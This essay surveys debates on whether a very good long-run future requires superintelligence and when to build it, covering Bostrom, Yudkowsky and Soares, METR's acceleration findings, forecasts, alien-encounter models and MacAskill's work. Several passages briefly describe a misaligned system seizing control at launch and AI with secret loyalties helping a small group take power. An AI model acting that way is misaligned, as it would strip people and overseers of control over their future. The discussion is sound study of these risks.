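# Does a good long-run future need AGI, and how fast should it be built?

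## What the question is and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Several large companies are working towards both. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether humanity should want either. They also disagree about timing. Some want superintelligence within years, some after generations, and some only once certain safeguards exist.

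Someone can want superintelligence to exist eventually and still oppose building it now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present know-how, hold both views. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) summarises their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as proposing a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Yet on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would "consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, and changed his mind when he recognised that making it safe would take separate and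 difficult work.

This position is consistent, because a person can believe that something is well worth having and that now is a terrible time to make it. The ban is their answer to how soon AGI should be built, while the remark about tragedy addresses whether it should ever be built.

### Whether to build it, and when

Bostrom comes close to "build it, and soon". He argues that people now alive have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves those of possible future generations for later work, so it would be wrong to quote him as wanting speed all things considered.

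Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a delay he presumes would be very long. He notes their suggestion that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the planet through the transition.

Others name a condition instead of a length of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The length of such a pause depends on how long the work takes, and if the work never succeeds, the pause never ends, even though nobody chose a permanent one.

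"Never build it" is harder to attribute to anyone as a settled aim. Bostrom opens his paper by mentioning calls for a "permanent halt", but his example is Yudkowsky and Soares, who by his own footnote do not want one. The confusion arises partly because an "indefinite" moratorium can mean one with no fixed end date or one that never ends. Two terms separate these meanings. A *pause* is a halt to some part of AI development that is meant to end, such as a five-year stop on training larger models. *Permanent relinquishment* means never building superintelligence, either by decision or through a pause that never ends. A treaty whose members renew it every decade for ten thousand years would amount to permanent relinquishment, whatever its drafters intended.

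### The terms

Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. Roughly, an AI system is AGI if it could replace a competent accountant, programmer or paralegal without special preparation for each job. It is superintelligence if it does better research than every living biologist and negotiates better than every diplomat. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is neither, even if it does this far better than chemists.

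An AI system is *aligned* if its aims are what its makers, or humanity, would want them to be. For example, an AI research assistant that reports a failed experiment as a failure, even though its training rewarded good-looking results, is aligned in that respect. Makers and humanity can want different things, so a superintelligence that served the would-be dictator who built it would be aligned with its maker but disastrous for everybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, rejects the common view that humanity will either fail at alignment and permanently lose control of its future, or succeed and have aligned AI take care of the remaining problems. The paper lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by the AI.

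An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny whose surveillance made revolt impossible, even if billions of people lived on for millennia, fed and housed, because they would have no prospect of anything better. A war that killed half of humanity would not be one if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, because the loss would not be permanent.

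The clause about lost potential means that a future can be a tragedy even if nothing visibly goes wrong. The *necessity claim* is that a very good long-run future requires superintelligence, so a peaceful and prosperous world of unassisted humans, however long it lasted, would still fall far short of what was possible. Anyone who accepts this claim and thinks the shortfall is large enough has to count permanently relinquishing superintelligence as an existential catastrophe in itself, while those who reject it can regard the same world as a perfectly good outcome. The claim concerns only whether superintelligence should ever exist, not when it should be built.

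How bad a delay or a disaster is also depends on whose interests one counts. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. An *impersonal view* counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices. Suppose that a fifty-year delay made superintelligence much safer. On a person-affecting view, the delay would still be a serious harm, since most of today's adults would die before superintelligence arrived. On an impersonal view, fifty years is a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years, and whether that future happens at all matters most. A writer can reason from either view without endorsing it, as Bostrom does with the person-affecting view in one paper.

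Bostrom illustrates the trade-off in delaying AGI by comparing humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of a fatal cardiac event every day, and that risk accumulates. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk but gives the patient many healthier years if it succeeds. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, which is a reason to wait, but the disease continues in the meantime.

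The danger on the operating table corresponds to *launch risk*, the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The standard example is a newly released system that turns out to be misaligned and seizes control. The untreated disease corresponds to *background risk*, the danger that accumulates each year while nobody has deployed superintelligence, such as the danger of nuclear war. (Some of the literature calls launch risk "transition risk" and background risk "state risk".) A background risk of only 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, so a society that waited a hundred years to avoid a 10% launch risk would have gained very little, even if the launch then went perfectly.

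Background risk covers different things on different moral views. On an impersonal view, it is mainly the chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AGI. On a person-affecting view, it also includes ordinary deaths, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about nuclear weapons and pandemics and still give very different estimates of the harm from a year's delay.

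The *rate of safety progress*, which corresponds to the surgeon's improving skill, is the proportion by which launch risk falls in each year of waiting. If launch risk is 20% today and the rate is 10% a year, the risk is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two, so each further year reduces the risk by a little less than the one before.

Waiting can also add risk by creating an *overhang*, which is computing power or know-how that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. If chip factories kept running through a three-year stop on training, the first company to resume could train a far larger model than any before it, without having learned from intermediate models.

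All of this treats the launch as a single event. Bostrom points out that it may instead be a long series of small advances and deployments. He keeps the simplification because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the same considerations to apply in messier cases.

### AI in late 2026, and the spread of forecasts

The question had little practical importance while AGI looked a lifetime away. It matters now because AI systems do a substantial part of the work of making better AI systems. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which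 is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thinks that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the models' abilities, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Human researchers still run the process and use the models mainly as assistants. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most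 important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's assessment is still worth more than a company's own account of itself, but for now readers have to take it largely on trust.

METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called on the whole industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

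Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows things down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's figures. They name the METR report as their biggest single reason for the change, so their dates share its uncertainties. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to update in this direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance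 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, is at the other end. Its median date for AGI is 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, whose newest edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so it is unclear how anyone will judge whether the prediction was right.

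Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The LEAP panel's AGI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs, while a superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's findings. But there is also disagreement about whether success on tidy test problems carries over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems reliably handle far shorter tasks than the benchmark-based forecasts imply. It also finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released nothing as detailed,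 so he and METR are largely describing different companies, and both could be right.

Past accuracy helps a little in choosing between them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters on how well they had predicted the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. This is a reason to give the near dates more weight than the LEAP median does, though eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who are right about the next benchmark can still be wrong about when AI will be able to do most people's jobs.

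## The argument that a very good future needs superintelligence

Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree that humanity should build superintelligence eventually, or agree that it never should. The main argument for building it eventually is the necessity claim, which rests on three premises:

1. Most of the value that the future could hold depends on problems that unaided humans would solve very slowly or never.
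2. Aligned superintelligence would solve those problems.
3. Nothing else would.

If all three are true, permanent relinquishment throws away most of what the future could have been worth.

The first premise treats "very slowly" and "never" as equally bad, but they need different support. If humans never work out how to live around other stars, any value those settlements would have had is lost, so anyone who argues from "never" has to explain what would stop humans permanently. If humans take a hundred thousand years and then have a billion years to enjoy the result, they lose about 0.01% of the time. Slowness matters only if something cuts the time short, so anyone who argues from slowness has to identify a deadline.

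The second premise is easy to accept if superintelligence means whatever degree of intelligence the problems require. Soares supports it by pointing out that humans can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, while a larger mind might attend to millions of complicated thoughts and the relations between them. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues that there is too little reason to believe that a system able to resolve major human problems is close, and questions the idea that society should worsen climate change now because superintelligence will repair the damage later. This is a good objection to betting on superintelligence soon, but it does little to undermine the premise, which would still be true if the system took five centuries to build.

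Everyday benefits don't support the third premise much either. *Positive Visions for AI* starts its survey of possible benefits with relief from mundane mental work, which people would welcome but which hardly requires superintelligence. The premise fails if narrow AI, enhanced humans or simply more time could achieve the same results as superintelligence.

### Soares's estimates for humanity without superintelligence

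Soares argued for the necessity claim in a 2022 essay, which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft. The essay compares four scenarios:

- Humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, and then use it.
- Humans never develop advanced AI or any radical amplification of their own intelligence.
- A random alien species, which has solved its own alignment problem, arrives tomorrow and takes over.
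- Humans deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

Soares ranks them in that order and thinks each is much worse than the one before, though he is much less sure that unaided humans would do better than aliens. This is why he, like Yudkowsky, opposes both building superintelligence now and giving it up forever.

He finds the second scenario so unlikely that he has to imagine a simulated universe whose operator keeps blocking superintelligence. If a real world went without it forever, he would suspect a permanent dictatorship hostile to any change in human biology. His estimates therefore apply to free people who can't build superintelligence. They leave out the harm that enforcing a ban for millions of years might do, so on his view actual relinquishment would probably go worse than he estimates.

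He sorts the possible outcomes into seven bins. The stake in each is the part of the universe humanity could reach before hitting the limits set by cosmic expansion or another civilisation's defended borders. The percentages are converted from his odds for the second scenario, and he describes these odds as rough, unstable and off the cuff.

| Outcome | What it means | If humans keep control | All cases together |
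|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty region, and with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
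| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0 | About 0 |

If humans keep control of their region, Soares's odds from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia are 10:50:2:5:5:1, which gives a 60/73, or 82%, chance of some kind of utopia. But he gives humans only a 20% chance of keeping control, with a 50% chance that evolved aliens conquer them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. The overall chance that unaided humans create a utopia is therefore 0.2 × 60/73, or about 16%. Soares and Bensinger's own rounded odds for all cases together come to 18%, and the rounding could easily account for the difference.

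Soares is quite optimistic about unaided people. He says he is not cynical about humanity and that people would probably do fine unless somebody else killed them. If there were no aliens, he would put the chance of a utopia at more than 80%.

His remaining case depends on the gap between a Weak Utopia and the best possible future, and his definition doesn't specify the size of that gap. A Weak Utopia could be worth 94% of the potential or 1% of it. The next table shows how much this matters. It counts a Strong Utopia as full value and everything below a Weak Utopia, including whatever the aliens create, as zero.

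| Worth of a Weak Utopia | Expected value if humans certainly keep control | Expected value with a 20% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the best future | 75% | 15% |
| 50% | 48% | 10% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

If there are no aliens and a Weak Utopia is worth half as much as the best future, people who never build superintelligence can expect nearly half of everything there is to gain. That is a large loss, but much smaller than losing nearly everything. The necessity claim is clearly true only if aliens are a serious threat or if merely human civilisations, however glorious, are worth a small fraction of what superintelligence could bring about.

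Soares states his conclusion more strongly than his numbers support. He guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than one with fully aligned superintelligence. But a 14% chance of at least 95% of the value is alone worth 13% of the maximum, so the expected loss with humans in control is less than a factor of eight (leaving aside the slim chance of a dystopia). Including the aliens, the loss is at most a factor of 38. He warns that some of his figures will turn out to be inconsistent. The 14% is the most likely source of the inconsistency, because he also writes that limiting human intelligence closes off a huge fraction of the potential value.

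That 82% also depends on more technology than the word "unaided" suggests. In a discussion below the essay, Bensinger explained that he takes the scenario to allow mind uploading, which means running human minds as software that can think much faster than a brain. Without uploading, he finds 82% implausibly high. Most supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence are not picturing a civilisation of a trillion fast digital people.

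Bensinger added that capturing even 1% of the future's value requires so many things to go right together that he would be surprised if a civilisation managed 1% but not 10% or 99%. If so, nearly all futures are worth either almost everything or almost nothing, and the worlds in the middle rows of the second table rarely occur. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures into these two classes. It rejects, among other justifications, the claim that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. If that is right, a Weak Utopia probably keeps a sizeable part of the possible value, and the necessity claim depends even more on the aliens.

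### Whether aliens set a deadline

Soares expects humanity to meet aliens because humans seem to have appeared early in cosmic history. If intelligent life almost never evolves, a species could arise at any time when the chemistry permits life. If it evolves easily, expanding civilisations would take over most of space early on and prevent new species from arising there, so any species that arose at all would arise early. Soares roughly estimates that humans appeared within about a billion years of when life first became possible, which he considers weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life evolves easily. He also infers that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, because closer ones would probably have reached Earth already.

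He took many of these ideas from the economist Robin Hanson, although he had not read *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which turned them into a model. The model starts from "hard steps", evolutionary transitions that take far longer on average than the time a planet has available. If intelligent life needs *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. Many small stars last far longer than the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. On most assumptions, more than 99% of it should appear after today.

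Hanson and colleagues explain why humans appeared so early by arguing that "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe. Any civilisation that arises in an empty region must therefore arise before then.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of the Earth. In their model, each hard step takes the same time on average as the interval left over at the end. Complex life on Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of a total of about 5.4 billion. Solving 5.4/(*n* + 1) = 1.1 gives *n* = 3.9. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5, and they use six as a cautious middle value. From this estimate, the date of humanity's appearance and the lack of visible alien territory in the sky, they calculate that humanity's descendants could meet a loud civilisation in roughly 200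 million to 2 billion years.

A reader of Soares's essay cited Hanson's figure as 500 million years and thought it undermined the argument. The reader pointed out that one million years is ten thousand generations, even at a century each. If each generation were a few points more intelligent than the last, the reader argued, humans would reach the limits of technology long before any aliens arrived. Bensinger replied that humans would reach only the limits of what humans can invent, and that a mind as large as Jupiter might invent much more. Bensinger added that even with identical fleets, such a mind could steer vast numbers of tiny machines at once while human pilots struggled to keep up.

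His reply works if people stay as they are. It works less well if they grow more intelligent with every generation, but Soares's scenario excludes such radical amplification, which counts as a substitute for superintelligence. Bensinger also agreed that a 500-year break from AI would mean losing a negligible share of the resources within reach. So even if the alien threat is real, it is no reason to hurry.

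Hanson's model also doesn't predict who would win. In its simulations, each civilisation stops expanding when it meets another. Soares has to add that humans without superintelligence would still be badly outmatched after hundreds of millions of years of preparation, and that most aliens would take advantage of this. He doesn't expect war between aliens and humans who have aligned superintelligence, because he thinks both would have reached the highest possible level of technology, and neither could destroy the other without using a lot of resources. His argument therefore depends on how far short of that level humans without superintelligence would stop, and nobody has any evidence about that.

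An 80% chance of conquest also looks too high because it leaves only 20% for the possibilities that no aliens are within reach, that humans can defend themselves and that the aliens leave them alone. Evidence that Soares calls weak to moderate can't support such confidence. If the chance of conquest were 20% instead, his other figures would give unaided humans a 66% chance of some kind of utopia.

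The timing of the encounter is even less certain, because the hard-steps model may be wrong. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that human evolution involved no hard steps. On this account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans. Each became possible only after the global environment had changed enough, which took geological ages. Humans appeared late in the planet's habitable life because the conditions they need arose late.

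Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the older model, and they concede that it fits some of the evidence well. The five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts. If their alternative is correct, Hanson's dates no longer have a basis. But the alternative also makes beings like humans a more probable result of evolution, so there might be more aliens, and the lack of any sign of them would need some other explanation.

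Even on the shortest of Hanson's dates, unaided humans would have 200 million years before the encounter, which is about 40,000 times as long as recorded history. The aliens therefore matter only to someone who counts value over hundreds of millions of years, and that person has to rely on an estimate that the next astronomical survey or a better theory of early life could change by a large factor.

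### Stagnation

A second argument that a very good future needs superintelligence is that a civilisation can also fail by stagnating, whether or not aliens exist. In his earlier work, Bostrom classed permanent stagnation as a separate kind of existential risk. In these cases humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the point where productivity and control over nature are close to the physically feasible maximum. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe, however decently people live.

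This supports the necessity claim only if a world without superintelligence would stagnate. An essay that circulated in 2025 among longtermists, who give the far future great moral weight, argues that it would. The essay compares a future that realises none of humanity's potential with one that realises 0.0000001% of it. The two differ by a billionth of that potential, so if a stagnant world realises that little, stagnation loses almost as much as extinction. But the conclusion depends entirely on the 0.0000001% figure, which the essay assumes rather than derives.

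Its reasons for thinking that people without advanced AI would stagnate are mostly lists of difficult tasks:

- Some scientific projects might take unaided humans millennia. But a few thousand years is a short time for a species that could last for millions, so this shows that AI would be faster, which is much less than showing that it is necessary.
- Protection against asteroids, engineered diseases and ecological collapse may require better prediction and coordination than humans can manage. The essay gives no evidence of such a limit, and asteroids are a poor example. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.
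- Self-replicating probes and settlements light years apart would need machines that act on their own, because instructions from Earth would take years to arrive. This is the best of the arguments. However, a machine that repairs itself and follows a plan need not be more intelligent than the people who built it.

The essay accepts that a prosperous future does not need all of these things. It claims only that such a future is so unlikely without AI as to be "practically infeasible", but this is an assumption. Its arguments make it plausible that progress without AI would be slow, but give no reason to think progress would stop.

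The essay's definition of AI is also broader than superintelligence. It includes any system that can plan, act on its own and understand its strategic situation, and many systems well below superintelligence would qualify. Someone could accept the whole essay and still favour a permanent ban on anything more intelligent than a good human engineer.

Soares defends the essay's conclusion but disagrees with its view of what unaided humans can do. He expects them to capture a great many stars eventually, provided that groups who dislike the existing order can always leave and try something new. He thinks hardly any natural threat could kill everyone once people have spread a little way through space. He sees a large risk of lasting failure only if nobody can leave, because then one bad system of government might trap everyone. This explains stagnation more convincingly than a shortage of intelligence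 does. It also suggests that free institutions and room to expand would reduce the danger whether or not anyone built superintelligence.

A civilisation would have to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, but it would have ample time to do so. Hanson and colleagues assume that complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, while the estimates that Mills and colleagues cite range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, so humans could wait 900 million years before setting out and still reach the far side in time.

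The philosopher William MacAskill worries about stagnation for a different reason. A society that stopped advancing might remain at a level of technology at which it could destroy itself but could not yet protect itself, and the longer it stayed there, the likelier a disaster would become. This kind of background risk does create a deadline. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than one in 20,000. If only superintelligence could reduce the risk, this would be a powerful argument for the necessity claim. But anything else that reduced it, such as better control of nuclear weapons and pathogens, would weaken the argument.

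### Knowing what to aim for

Technology may not be the main obstacle to a very good future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a civilisation could avoid every near-term catastrophe and still miss most of the value available to it, because it did not know what was best or did not pursue it. He and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays in the series, define a "best feasible future" as the outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least 50%.

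MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a future worth 10% of the best possible if it does. On these figures, removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the maximum value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

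The low figure of 10% comes from the view that only a small share of possible futures are near-best. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity to an expedition looking for an uninhabited island. The crew might succeed because the island is large and close, as humanity might if many different societies would be near-best. They might navigate well, as humanity would if most people came to see what is good and acted on it. Or they might send out small boats, only one of which has to arrive, just as a minority who see what is good might trade and compromise with everyone else. The two essays argue that few kinds of society would be near-best and that most people probably won't come to see what is good and act on it.

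One of their reasons is that the value of a future may depend on multiplying several factors rather than adding them. Suppose five things matter, such as how widely life spreads, how happy people are and whether society treats digital minds fairly. A civilisation that scores 60% on each would achieve only about 8% of the maximum value, yet people living there might see nothing badly wrong. MacAskill thinks the utopia most people imagine, with plenty for everyone and none of today's obvious evils, could be only a little better than the present compared with how good the future could be.

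If he is right, the case for superhuman help looks strong at first. A crew looking for a small island wants an excellent navigator, and people who still disagree about the moral status of animals after thousands of years might welcome similar help with moral questions. Soares gives this as one of his long-run reasons for wanting superintelligence. He thinks the question of what the future should look like is subtle, and that humanity would answer it better with reliable superintelligent thinking to draw on. He also thinks an aligned system might put up some guardrails and hand many of the decisions back to people.

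But even if a narrow target makes good navigation valuable, it doesn't follow that only a superintelligence can provide it. MacAskill's near-term aim is "viatopia", a state of society from which people can guide themselves to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would have very little existential risk, many competing moral views and careful procedures for large decisions. One proposal for achieving it is a long period of collective deliberation, which might work without superintelligence if it lasted long enough and no faction captured it. It is doubtful that humans could keep up an open debate for thousands of years, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence could settle moral disagreements either. People would also find it hard to tell whether a superintelligence's advice was wise or merely persuasive.

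The narrow target is a better argument against haste. A society that settles its future quickly will do so with the values of whoever is in charge, and MacAskill thinks these are very likely to be wrong in some important way. *How to Make the Future Better*, the last essay of the series, draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar to explain how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the systems best at strategy, hacking or weapons design. One of the ways the series lists to keep humanity's options open is to slow the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress once AI systems do most AI research.

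*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that humanity cannot always put off moral questions until a superintelligence can give guidance on them. For instance, somebody has to decide who will control the first superintelligence before it exists, and a ruler who already controls it may not want its advice.

Bensinger is less worried about selfish rulers. The same reader who raised Hanson's estimate suggested that even well-aligned AI might serve whichever person or group seized power, with results ranging from losing 20% or 30% of the future's value to something far worse than an empty universe. Bensinger replied that the universe is too large for selfishness to explain such a loss. He argued that satisfying the selfish wishes of everyone alive would take less than a hundredth of the energy in one galaxy, and that a ruler gains nothing by making the rest worse. This may be true of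 greed, but it doesn't address rulers who have firm and mistaken ideas about how everyone else should live. MacAskill's argument is mainly about such mistakes, which could spread to every galaxy the ruler's successors reached.

His figures also show a weakness in the usual statement of the necessity claim, which compares relinquishment with the best use of superintelligence rather than the use people would probably make of it. MacAskill has mostly futures with advanced AI in mind, and he values them at about 10% of the best given survival, or 8% once the risk to survival is included. That is lower than Soares's estimate for unaided humans in several rows of the second table. The comparison is loose because the two men use different scales, but it shows that superintelligence could be necessary for the best future and still make the average future worse if people built it carelessly.

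### How much depends on one's theory of value

The total value of a future depends on how large it is and how good each part is. Without superintelligence, humans might still create a large future by slowly settling the galaxy. Matching the quality would be harder, because the best lives may belong to minds that no human could design. So even someone who thinks that twice as many equally good lives are always twice as valuable would need to believe that those minds would have far better lives than the happiest humans before accepting that a very good future needs superintelligence. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes a closely related assumption about the best uses of resources. The argument is simpler for anyone who thinks that humans will never leave Earth, because one planet is tiny compared with the loud civilisations in Hanson's model, each of which comes to control at least 100,000 galaxies.

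The claim weakens quickly if value levels off with scale. Suppose one flourishing planet achieves half of all the value there could ever be, and each tenfold increase in size closes half of the remaining gap. Ten planets are then worth 75% of the maximum and a hundred planets about 88%. A human civilisation of a thousand planets around nearby stars would be near-best, at about 94%, while using a negligible share of the universe. On this view, superintelligence could add little beyond protecting that civilisation.

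Other people think a flourishing Earth is enough. They might say that leaving distant galaxies empty wrongs no one, or that what matters is continuing human relationships, arts and traditions, which a universe of strange new minds would not preserve. MacAskill could answer that they underestimate how much better things might be and should be unsure of their moral views. But he also warns that abstract arguments like his can lead people astray, and anyone who finds the conclusion absurd may reasonably suspect the premises.

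This disagreement affects when to build superintelligence, even for people who agree about everything else. Suppose superintelligence would bring either the best future or nothing, while permanent relinquishment would certainly secure a future of some lesser value. For someone who puts that value at 90% of the best, superintelligence is worth building only once the launch risk has fallen below 10%. If the value is 48%, as in the second row of the earlier table when humans certainly keep control, any launch risk below 52% is acceptable in principle. For someone who values an Earthbound future at a thousandth of a percent, the limit is 99.999%. None of these people should launch at their highest acceptable risk if waiting would make the launch safer. But the first might have to wait a very long time, and would have reason never to build superintelligence if safety research stalled with the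 launch risk still at 15%.

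## Whether narrow AI, enhanced humans or slow progress could do the job

The main alternatives to superintelligence are AI that stays a tool, people more intelligent than anyone alive today, and ordinary progress over centuries. Any of these might be enough for a very good future by itself, in which case superintelligence would not be necessary. Or it might only help people build superintelligence more safely, which would be a reason to wait but not to give up on building it.

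### AI that stays a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive work). He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that did the same could replace them. He proposes that nobody build a system that combines all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He calls systems within this limit "Tool AI".

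Aguirre would allow an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. He would also allow AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which is extremely capable at one game. He would even allow systems that have two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), such as a brilliant general adviser that only answers questions, although he thinks these need much closer management. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he compares a chainsaw, which can kill its owner but has no aims of its own, with a pet tiger.

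Developers could also combine several tools into one system. For example, one program might read the medical literature, a second might propose drugs, ordinary software might check them for known toxic effects, and a chemist might approve each step. The system could do a wide range of difficult work even though no component would come close to AGI.

Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions in such a system. Where it acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide this, for instance by showing that an operator can always switch the system off. Such proofs now work only for short programs and simple properties, so the control he requires for the most powerful tools does not exist yet.

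Aguirre thinks humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and better tools would let them do more. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real loss. Microsoft AI, which wants a contained "humanist superintelligence", says the gains of the coming decades look much harder to achieve without AI. But the gains it lists, such as better healthcare, economic growth and new kinds of energy, are the ones Aguirre expects from tools.

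Tool AI may be unable to solve the hardest problems. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. To find solutions nobody has thought of, a system must be free to set its own goals, look for information and judge which strategies are promising. If this is right, tool AI would fail at roughly the problems for which AGI is said to be necessary. The objection seems weaker where success is easy to measure, as in Go, because people can set the goal and leave only the search to the machine. It is more serious for open-ended work, such as finding a good political system for a civilisation spread over many stars.

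Another difficulty is that Aguirre wrote his proposal in March 2025. He considers tools "probably manageable" if they stay about as capable as the best systems of that time. Capabilities have grown so quickly since then that a government adopting his plan in late 2026 would have to withdraw some existing systems or manage ones much more capable than those he had in mind.

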